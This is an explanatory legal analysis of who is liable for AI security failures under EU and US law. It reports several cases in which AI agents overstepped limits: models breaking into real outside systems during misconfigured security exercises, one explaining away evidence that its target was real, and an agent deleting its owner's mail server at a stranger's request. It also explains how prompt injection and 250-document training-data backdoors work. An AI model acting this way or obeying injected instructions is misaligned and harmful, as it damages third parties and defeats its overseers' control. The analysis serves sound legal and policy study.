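# AI security failures that fall between cybersecurity law, product liability and AI rules

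## Four security failures and three bodies of law

An AI security failure occurs when someone turns an AI system against the people it works for or copies it without permission, or when the system breaks into computers it was not allowed to enter. Four kinds do not clearly belong to any one body of law. In prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions that an outsider hid in something it was reading. In data poisoning, someone plants material in a model's training data that makes the model misbehave later. In weight theft, someone copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. In the most recent kind, an AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers although no one asked it to. Agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code, with little supervision. In the European Union and the United States, cybersecurity law, product liability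 and the newer AI rules each cover some part of these failures, but people still dispute who must prevent them and who must pay.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review with government backing, also found it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims can sue AI companies as they would any other company, but they may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and several companies have usually contributed to the system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) credits the phrase "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that it is hard to hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine it does not control, so society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do. Lawmakers have other options, since a court can make a company pay for something it did not control, and a legislature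 can require precautions without deciding who was at fault.

### How the failures work

These failures can be compared with an ordinary software bug, in which a line of code is wrong. Given the same input, the bug usually goes wrong in the same way, so engineers can reproduce it, correct the line and send out a patch. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a famous example. Many websites used to pass a visitor's typing to a database in a way that let an attacker enter a database command where the site expected, say, a surname. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never run the text as a command, and the flaw is now rare.

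Security professionals often misjudge prompt injection because it looks like the same problem. Suppose a recruiter has a language model score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model may well comply, because it has no separate channel for commands. It receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to favour the recruiter's words, or can mark the CV as data, and both measures make the attack less likely to succeed. Neither fully separates commands from data, as the fix for the database flaw did, and David C sees a good chance that nothing ever will. The practical advice is to assume that the model will sometimes fall for the trick and to limit what it can do then, for example by denying an agent that reads email from strangers any power its owner would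 refuse to a stranger.

This matters for the law because, if no one can remove the weakness, deciding which permissions an agent gets is a safety decision. Often the business that uses the agent makes that decision, rather than the company that trained the model.

Data poisoning happens much earlier, during training. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. A poisoner plants text there to create a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that the model learns and shows only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much planted text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250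 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

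The experiment does not settle how easily someone could poison a leading commercial model, because frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters and a backdoor that produces gibberish is very different from one that steals data. Souly and colleagues did find the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The legal difficulty is detection, since a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears and can therefore pass the usual tests. When it does misbehave, the cause may be a web page that someone posted years earlier, and the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been introduced.

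Of the four failures, weight theft is the closest to ordinary crime. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights, a discrete digital object that a company can isolate and guard, with a developer's know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. Guarding weights is still hard. In its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote an earlier RAND report on the subject, counts 38 routes to theft and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. SecurityWeek pointed out in June 2024 that a thief can copy weights without altering the original, so the owner may never notice.

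A thief may steal a model through an ordinary software bug that the developer can patch. But the patch doesn't affect the stolen copy, which the developer cannot update, monitor or switch off. The people that copy later harms may have had no dealings with the developer.

When an AI agent breaks into a system without being asked to, there is no attacker in the usual sense. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during security exercises. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the exercise. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a comparable case that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human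 directed".

The idea of a bug fits these incidents poorly. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when staff restarted the same run from various points, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Staff also searched the company's production models and training data, back to the Claude 4 series, for the source of a tendency to explain away evidence that the surroundings were real, which contributed to the worst incident. They found no single root cause. But the incidents also involved an ordinary mistake. The exercises were meant to be cut off from the internet, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if they had been. A lawyer for the injured company would surely start with that mistake, because a court can judge a misconfigured network without any theory of how models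 reason.

### Who is involved

Five parties recur in these failures. The attacker plants the text, the data or the spyware. The developer, which the EU's AI legislation calls the "provider", trains the model. The deployer is the business or person that puts the AI system into use, and the user is whoever works with it daily. The injured outsider is harmed by the system but has no other connection with it. In the recruiting example, the applicant with the doctored CV is the attacker, the recruitment firm is the deployer, its employee is the user, and the honest candidate who loses the interview is the outsider.

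In real cases, roles are rarely divided so clearly. In Anthropic's exercises the developer was also the deployer, and an outside partner had built the tests. Between developer and deployer there is often another company, or a group of volunteers, whose software connects the model to email, files and other tools. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how this complicates blame. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, chat channels and largely unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. In one case an agent wiped out its owner's mail server at the request of someone who had no authority over the agent, and the owner did not know about the request. The researchers list five candidates for blame without choosing among them: the person who asked, the agent that acted, the owner who had set no access controls, the makers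 of the connecting software who gave the agent such wide powers, and the developer whose training left the model open to that kind of pressure.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so no one can sue it or put it on trial. Liability can fall only on the people and companies around it. Employers are liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that this doctrine does not extend to an AI agent's owner, because an AI system cannot be an employee or an agent in the legal sense.

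### What each body of law is for

Cybersecurity law determines who must secure systems and report failures, and who has committed a crime. In Europe, several statutes impose the duties to secure and report. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists laws that may apply to a single AI agent, including the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products; the GDPR, the data protection regulation; and separate laws for essential services and for financial firms. Which of them apply depends on what the agent does and who uses it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) calls the EU's cybersecurity rules a patchwork that is difficult to disentangle. On the criminal side, the main US federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits hacking.

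Product liability law determines who pays for harm caused by a defective product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or, in many American courts, if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer. In Europe liability is strict, so the victim need not prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. The limit on damage matters because security failures often cause pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, such as the sales a business loses when it cannot take orders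 for a week. Negligence, a much older rule that exists alongside product liability, requires anyone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care to pay for it.

AI rules set out what a company must do before and after it releases a system. The EU's AI Act imposes security requirements on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness or university applications, and on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. An assistant that answers a shop's email will often fall outside the high-risk class, even where the Act's security requirements apply to the model inside it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires transparency and incident reports from developers of the largest models. As *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* notes, the AI Act sets duties in advance and has no civil liability rules of its own, so victims must seek compensation under other laws.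 *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) credits the European rules with following an action from provider to deployer to the person overseeing the system, but objects that the duties on the most advanced models still centre on the model itself.

### Four tests and an ordinary theft

Whether a failure has a legal owner comes down to four tests:

1. Prevention: must someone prevent it?
2. Reporting: must someone report it?
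3. Recovery: can the victim recover the loss?
4. Punishment: can a court punish anyone?

Theft through a flaw in accounting software shows how the three bodies of law apply. DataBreach.com's *Cl0p or Flop* (2025) reports that criminals linked to the Cl0p group broke into Oracle's E-Business Suite on a large scale in 2025, using software that many organisations rely on for finance, personnel records and supplier management.

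Both the software maker and its customers had a part in prevention, since the maker has to fix flaws and the customers have to install the fixes. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will make most of the maker's part binding from December 2027, while the GDPR already requires a business to secure the personal data it handles. Because both parties have duties, each can blame the other. CRN's *Oracle Now Says ‘Critical’ Zero-Day Flaw Behind Data Extortion Attacks, Releases Patch* reports that Oracle first suggested the thieves had got in through customers who had neglected the July patches. Within days, Oracle instead linked the thefts to a separate flaw, which an attacker could use remotely without logging in, and released a new patch.

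The law on reporting is also fairly clear. The GDPR requires businesses to notify the regulator of most leaks of personal data, every US state has a law on notifying the people affected, and since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report vulnerabilities, as Mishcon de Reya notes. Affected people are not always satisfied with how companies keep them informed. One of the lawsuits in Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Facing Two New Class Actions Over Customer Data Breach* (2025) accuses Oracle and some of its customers of "a strategy of silence".

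Recovery is possible but far from certain. MLex's *Oracle, Estee Lauder hit with data breach negligence suit following cyberattack* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a plaintiff sued the software maker and a business customer together, so he did not have to choose between them at the outset. Rulings in two other data thefts differed. A federal judge in Pennsylvania let employees and customers of a hacked casino proceed with a negligence claim against its owners but dismissed the rest of their case, according to Mealey's *Only Negligence Claim Survives Dismissal In Casino Ransomware Attack Case* (2026). A judge in Michigan dismissed a similar claim because the employees had not adequately set out their damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grede Holdings Beats Employees’ Lawsuit Over 2025 Data Breach* (2026), though it was clear which rule applied and whom to sue.

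Punishment is the simplest question, because the thieves broke in intentionally and that is a crime. The police may not be able to catch a gang in another country, but that doesn't change the legal answer.

The Oracle dispute was manageable because engineers could find the flaw. It has a catalogue number, a list of affected versions and a dated patch, and a court can use those facts to work out who could have done what, and when. A court would have much less evidence of this kind for a poisoned model, or for an agent that attacks in some reruns but not others.

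### Gaps and overlaps

People complain of a legal "gap" in two different situations. A true gap exists when, under at least one of the four tests, nobody has the duty, the debt or the guilt. In an overlap, several parties owe duties and each can point to another. The injured outsider may not notice the difference, since either way no one pays. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite", which describes an overlap rather than a gap. A true gap needs a new rule, whereas an overlap needs a way to rank or divide existing duties, and the law has tools for that. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, a victim can claim the whole loss from any one of several liable companies and leave them to divide the cost afterwards.

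The mail server case looks like an overlap. At least three sets of people could have prevented the loss, and the hard part is choosing among them. Prompt injection in general tends to create overlaps, because the developer, the deployer and the maker of the connecting software can each reduce the risk but none can remove it. The break-ins during tests come closer to a true gap, at least for punishment. Hacking laws require a person with a guilty state of mind, the model cannot stand trial, and there may be no human who intended harm to any outside system. For recovering damages, the same incident may be an overlap, since a developer, a testing partner and whoever configured the network could all face negligence claims. One event can therefore be a gap for punishment and an overlap for recovery, and much of the argument about "the AI liability gap" fails to separate the two.

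A loss that one statute doesn't cover may still be covered by other law. The Product Liability Directive compensates only people, so a company that loses a week's trade because of someone else's AI agent gets nothing under it. But the Directive leaves national negligence and contract law in place, and the company may be able to recover its losses there. Establishing a gap in the law requires checking every route to compensation, and people who claim there is a gap often check only one.

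*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats it as settled that AI systems cause harm of a kind the law recognises, and takes the open question to be which framework sorts out who is responsible for which part of it. Four positions compete to answer that:

- Existing law is enough, because courts can apply negligence, contract, product liability and the hacking statutes to AI as they did to earlier technologies.
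- Developers should face new liability, because they shape the model's behaviour and can best afford to make it safer.
- Lawmakers should set security duties in advance, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and some of these harms cannot be undone.
- The business using the AI should bear the risk, because it decides what the system may touch and takes the profit from using it.

The positions can be combined. The EU already combines two of them by imposing security duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act and strict liability for software under the Product Liability Directive. The positions diverge when money is short or the facts are unclear, and someone has to decide which party should have acted first.

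## The case that existing law is enough

In the United States, the best-known defenders of existing law are in or close to the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the surest way to make AI safe is to hold the companies that make it "liable for what they build and generate", as Bracken (2026) reported in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

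The argument is mostly about incentives. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to prevent it, and it knows more about those agents than an official drafting a rule. Liability also covers technology that no legislator foresaw, because a judge asks whether the company behaved reasonably, not whether it followed a list of precautions written two years earlier. Large companies can also bend new rules in their favour, and Bessent warned the same committee against "regulatory capture" by the big AI labs. He has applied the principle of developer responsibility to a real case, and *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he called the break-in at Hugging Face the "responsibility of the OpenAI management".

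Much of Bessent's testimony, though, opposed a "liability exemption" that he said the labs wanted. Refusing an exemption keeps present law in place, but it doesn't show that present law covers any particular failure. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, outlined a legal argument for that to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he named two existing ways to hold AI companies accountable: the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and state tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence. He called the common law, which judges develop case by case, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations.

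Ohm's testimony only partly supports the view that existing law is enough. He also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, and he cautioned that hacking laws may fall short where someone has to prove intent. Even if negligence law can reach a careless developer, Congress may prefer strict liability because it spares the victim from proving carelessness.

The most detailed defence of this view is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, concluded that judges can deal with AI by extending existing doctrines a step at a time, as they did with earlier technologies. The paper does not bind any court, and it covers only harm that no one set out to cause. American courts need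 not follow English law, but American negligence law grew out of it and addresses much the same questions.

### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a developer sells an accounting firm a coding agent that can delete files without asking for confirmation. An attacker hides an instruction in a public code library. The agent reads the library, follows the instruction and deletes records that the firm holds for a client. The client has no contract with the developer, so it sues the developer for negligence and has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

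Duty means the developer was legally obliged to take care towards people in the client's position. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's analysis of the taskforce's statement, explains that this is harder to prove further up the supply chain. The maker of a narrow tool may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to spot and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes none for uses it could not foresee, and such models have a very wide range of uses. A coding agent is closer to a narrow tool because its maker built it to change files. If a different company developed the model inside the agent, that company has a better defence than the agent's maker.

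Breach means falling short of what a reasonable company would have done. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a confirmation step would cost $200,000 a year in lost convenience and would remove a one-in-ten yearly chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the developer should have added the step. But nobody has reliable values for the probability, and the two sides' experts would dispute it.

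Causation normally requires proof that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. This may be hard to prove when a model behaves differently from one run to the next, but the taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. If the agent wiped the files in 600 of 1,000 runs without a confirmation step and in 20 of 1,000 with it, a court could find that the missing step probably caused the loss. A developer that kept no logs would not necessarily benefit, because English judges can draw inferences against a party whose poor records created the uncertainty. As a last resort, a claimant could cite *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which the House of Lords accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk of a disease, because it was scientifically impossible to show whose breach had caused it. Courts have not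 applied that exception outside personal injury.

The remaining element is damage of a kind that negligence law compensates. If an agent disables a hospital's equipment and a patient is hurt, the injury clearly qualifies. Most security failures cause financial loss instead, and a claim for that may fail even if the developer was plainly careless.

### The Federal Trade Commission and data protection law

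Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce it without proving negligence. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them.

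The agency has used this power against poor data security for more than twenty years and has usually settled. The hotel group Wyndham fought the case that the FTC brought after hackers took the card details of more than 600,000 customers. It argued that the FTC had never published rules on what security it expected. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015 and let the case proceed. That ruling is about the best precedent for the existing-law view, because it means an agency can act against bad security under a general statute from before the computer age. A different appeals court set a limit in 2018, when it threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" security programme without saying what that meant.

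In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than fifty pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, and the investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The request for marketing material suggests that the agency is considering a deception case, which would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. An unfairness case looks like a worse fit for a break-in at Hugging Face, where the immediate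 victim was a company and not a consumer.

State officials are using similar laws. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a letter of 3 August 2026 in which fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident because the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Alabama and California followed with subpoenas. Existing law has therefore at least produced investigations within weeks, which a new statute could not have done. It is less clear what existing law will do for victims. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of it, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers through the federal courts.

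European data protection law is stronger on this point. Article 32 of the GDPR requires any organisation that handles personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a violation, including distress. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted both articles in a case about hackers who had published the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove it was adequate. It also held that the fear of someone misusing the data can count as damage, and that the organisation cannot escape liability merely because criminals carried out the hack.

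Data protection law places heavy demands on a business whose email agent follows a hidden instruction and sends customer files to a stranger, and it does so without any special law on AI. But it protects only personal data, and only the people whom the data describe can claim under it, so a company that loses its source code or a week's trade cannot. Compensation can also be small. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 would be appropriate for someone who had merely lost control of data scraped from Facebook. The AI developer may not be liable under it at all if the model ran on the business's own machines and the developer never handled the data.

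### Losses that are only financial

A careless company generally does not owe strangers compensation for pure economic loss. *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), an English case, shows how fine the distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable losses can be. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts while the power was off. American courts make a similar distinction. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover compensation for lost trade.

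Judges adopted the rule because financial harm spreads so far. One cut cable can cost a whole town money, and a company liable for all those losses could not predict its liability or insure against it. This reasoning is even stronger for AI. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) points out that a defect in one widely used model could affect thousands of users at once. A judge who worries about unlimited liability will therefore see no reason here to relax the rule.

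Clyde & Co also gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system underestimates demand at Christmas. The retailer has a contract with its supplier, which may determine who bears the loss. An outsider whose systems go down because of someone else's AI agent has no such contract, and the economic loss rule may also defeat its negligence claim. It can try to show that it lost property, but courts disagree about whether deleted data count as property.

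Defenders of existing law can point to exceptions. Courts often allow the claim where the parties had a special relationship, or where the duty to take care arose independently of any contract. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let a medical centre's employees sue in negligence after hackers stole their data and used it to file false tax returns, although their losses were financial. The employer had required them to hand over the data, so it owed them a duty to protect it. German law generally excludes pure economic loss from ordinary negligence claims, but French law has no such exclusion. These exceptions help employees and customers much more than they help a stranger whose only link to the developer is that its agent attacked them. The case that existing law is enough is weakest for that stranger, who may have to rely on hacking statutes that allow civil claims,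 such as the CFAA.

### When a criminal did the damage

Most security failures involve a crime by a third party, and the developer will argue that this crime, not its own carelessness, caused the harm. In legal terms, the developer is claiming that an intervening act broke the chain of causation. American courts accept this argument when the crime was unforeseeable, but reject it when the danger of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder had assaulted and robbed in the hallway, because the landlord had let security lapse despite knowing that crime in the building was rising. The court in *Dittman* applied the same reasoning to hackers.

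Prompt injection fits this pattern. The purpose of limiting an agent's powers is to contain hidden instructions from strangers, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has warned publicly about such instructions since at least 2025. A developer that ignored the warning could hardly claim to be surprised by an attack.

The English taskforce is more cautious about holding developers liable when criminals misuse their systems. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that liability is unlikely unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the company failed to prevent misuse when it could and should have done. Liability for a more general-purpose system would require more extreme circumstances. The taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison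 because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than a knife. The comparison also fits prompt injection poorly, because the attacker hijacks an agent that belongs to someone else, and a lock that fails to keep burglars out would be a closer comparison.

By contrast, where an AI system causes harm on its own, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Every published incident therefore strengthens the next victim's case. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer that tests hacking agents would struggle to call another break-in unforeseeable. But according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also concedes that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further, which fits poorly with its main conclusion that the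 law can already cope.

### Reasonable care without a settled standard

Surgeons can testify about normal practice when a colleague is accused of negligence, but few witnesses can do the same for the developer of an AI agent, because the practice is new and changes every few months. The taskforce expects judges to rely on industry guidance, expert evidence and records of how the company chose and tested its model. These sources leave a wide range of defensible answers about what counts as reasonable care. Because nobody can make prompt injection impossible, a victim has to name a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have added, not just show that an attack succeeded. Most of the evidence about which safeguards were practical is in the developer's own files.

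Those who think existing law is enough can reply with a good precedent, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off the American coast in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have received weather warnings, and few tug owners at the time supplied one. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Courts can therefore set a standard before an industry has one, and other AI developers would learn from the first few judgments what to do.

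This reply has two difficulties. First, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports. If the developer and the deployer both took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. Defenders may answer that the law treats most accidents this way, though the strict liability Ohm calls for would change that. Second, courts can take years to decide a case. The tugboat owners waited four years for a judgment, but tug radios changed little between 1928 and 1932. A judgment on an AI agent four years after the harm would concern a model that its developer had probably retired long before.

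## The case for new liability on AI developers

If an employee breaks into another firm's servers to finish a task faster, the employer may have to pay even if it supervised him well. But if an AI agent does the same, the victim has to prove that a company was careless.

This difference is why Gabriel Weil warns that no one may be liable for what an agent does. For now, the gap is narrower than his warning suggests. Anthropic's misconfigured exercises look like ordinary carelessness, which negligence law can deal with. But as developers adopt better precautions, a larger share of the remaining harm will come from companies that a court would not find negligent.

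A careless company may escape liability for harm it could not have foreseen. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that agents make this part of negligence law hard to apply, because neither the user nor the developer can predict the steps an agent will choose. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000. Some scholars reply that a court need only ask whether failures of this general kind were foreseeable, and they plainly are. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but it doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame between user and developer.

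### The argument for strict liability

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He developed the theory in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which mainly proposes strict liability for the developers of the most capable models. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

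One argument for new liability is that most of the evidence a victim needs to prove negligence is in the developer's files. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls such proof "an impossible burden" for victims. That overstates the difficulty in American courts, which can order a defendant to hand over documents, but a small business may not be able to afford experts to interpret them.

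Another argument for new liability concerns harm that good precautions don't prevent. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Prompt injection is the obvious example of such a risk.

Economists are most persuaded by the argument that developers control how much risky activity they undertake as well as how carefully they do it. If each agent, after every reasonable precaution, still has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of doing $5 million of damage to outsiders, the expected damage is $50 per agent per year. An agent worth only $30 a year to the developer and its customers combined would then do more harm than good. Under negligence law, the developer owes nothing for that harm and can profitably run a million such agents. Under strict liability, it would have to find a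 better safeguard or run fewer agents, and it would have a reason to look for safeguards that no court had yet thought of.

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Training a frontier model may well meet the second condition, because only a handful of companies do it. The first is harder to meet. A model that helped someone make a bioweapon would threaten physical harm, but most security failures cost money and injure nobody, so the doctrine wouldn't cover them unless judges or legislators extended it.

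*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) is another obstacle. A tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a Chicago suburb, and the railway that had to pay for the clean-up sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was good enough. An AI company could make the same argument about a test network that someone forgot to disconnect from the internet, but it would have more trouble doing so for prompt injection.

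Strict liability also does little about a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it. Weil's answer is to charge the company earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. In simplified form, the extra award is

D = (q × U) ÷ p

where q is the chance of the disaster, U is the part of the loss that the company could not pay, and p is the chance of the smaller accident. With a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that leaves $4.5 trillion unpaid, the missing expected liability is $450 million. If the smaller accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the court should add $4.5 billion to the damages for it.

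Nobody can estimate q with any confidence, so a court might be choosing between awards that differ a thousandfold. American judges also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that a punitive award of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil's plan for catastrophes would therefore need bigger legal changes than strict liability would.

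### Four American proposals

Courts could adopt strict liability on their own, but that would take years and might produce different rules in every state. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make the law consistent or fair without federal legislation. Members of Congress have since made several proposals. None had become law as of December 2026, and any bill Congress doesn't pass before its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

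The oldest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee, and Durbin is about to retire from the Senate. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes that bill as already introduced. A week after the announcement, Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment that she had not yet introduced. The Future of Life Institute published its bill in July 2026 as a template for legislators to adopt.

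| Proposal | Who is liable | Harm covered | Standard | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Damage or loss from hacking | Developers: no reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known the agent could hack. Operators: recklessness | Reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that their agents cause | Liability despite reasonable care | Reasonable care is not a defence |
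| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and in some cases deployers | Injury, property damage, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Negligence, broken warranty, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | For strict liability, that a deployer's substantial modification alone caused the harm |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophes only | Strict liability, with no need to prove a defect | Neither care nor the model's autonomy is a defence |

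The Hawley–Murphy bill is the most closely tailored to the break-ins of 2026. It would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking statute, which depends largely on human intent. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news article, that the bill would make both groups criminally and civilly liable and let the federal and state attorneys general pursue them. Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. Yet the test for developers is close to ordinary negligence, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would still owe nothing and Weil's gap would remain. The bill would be valuable to victims of careless developers, because "loss" under the CFAA includes the cost of responding to an attack and revenue lost while systems are down, so a company could recover financial losses that negligence law often excludes.

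The bill would cover prompt injection or a poisoned model only if the agent went on to hack something. If a hidden instruction tricks an email agent into forwarding customer files, the agent may never break into anything, because its owner gave it access to those files. The bill would also do little about weight theft. The thief is already a criminal, and someone who ran the stolen model as a hacking agent could be liable as its operator, but a developer with poor security would probably not be liable.

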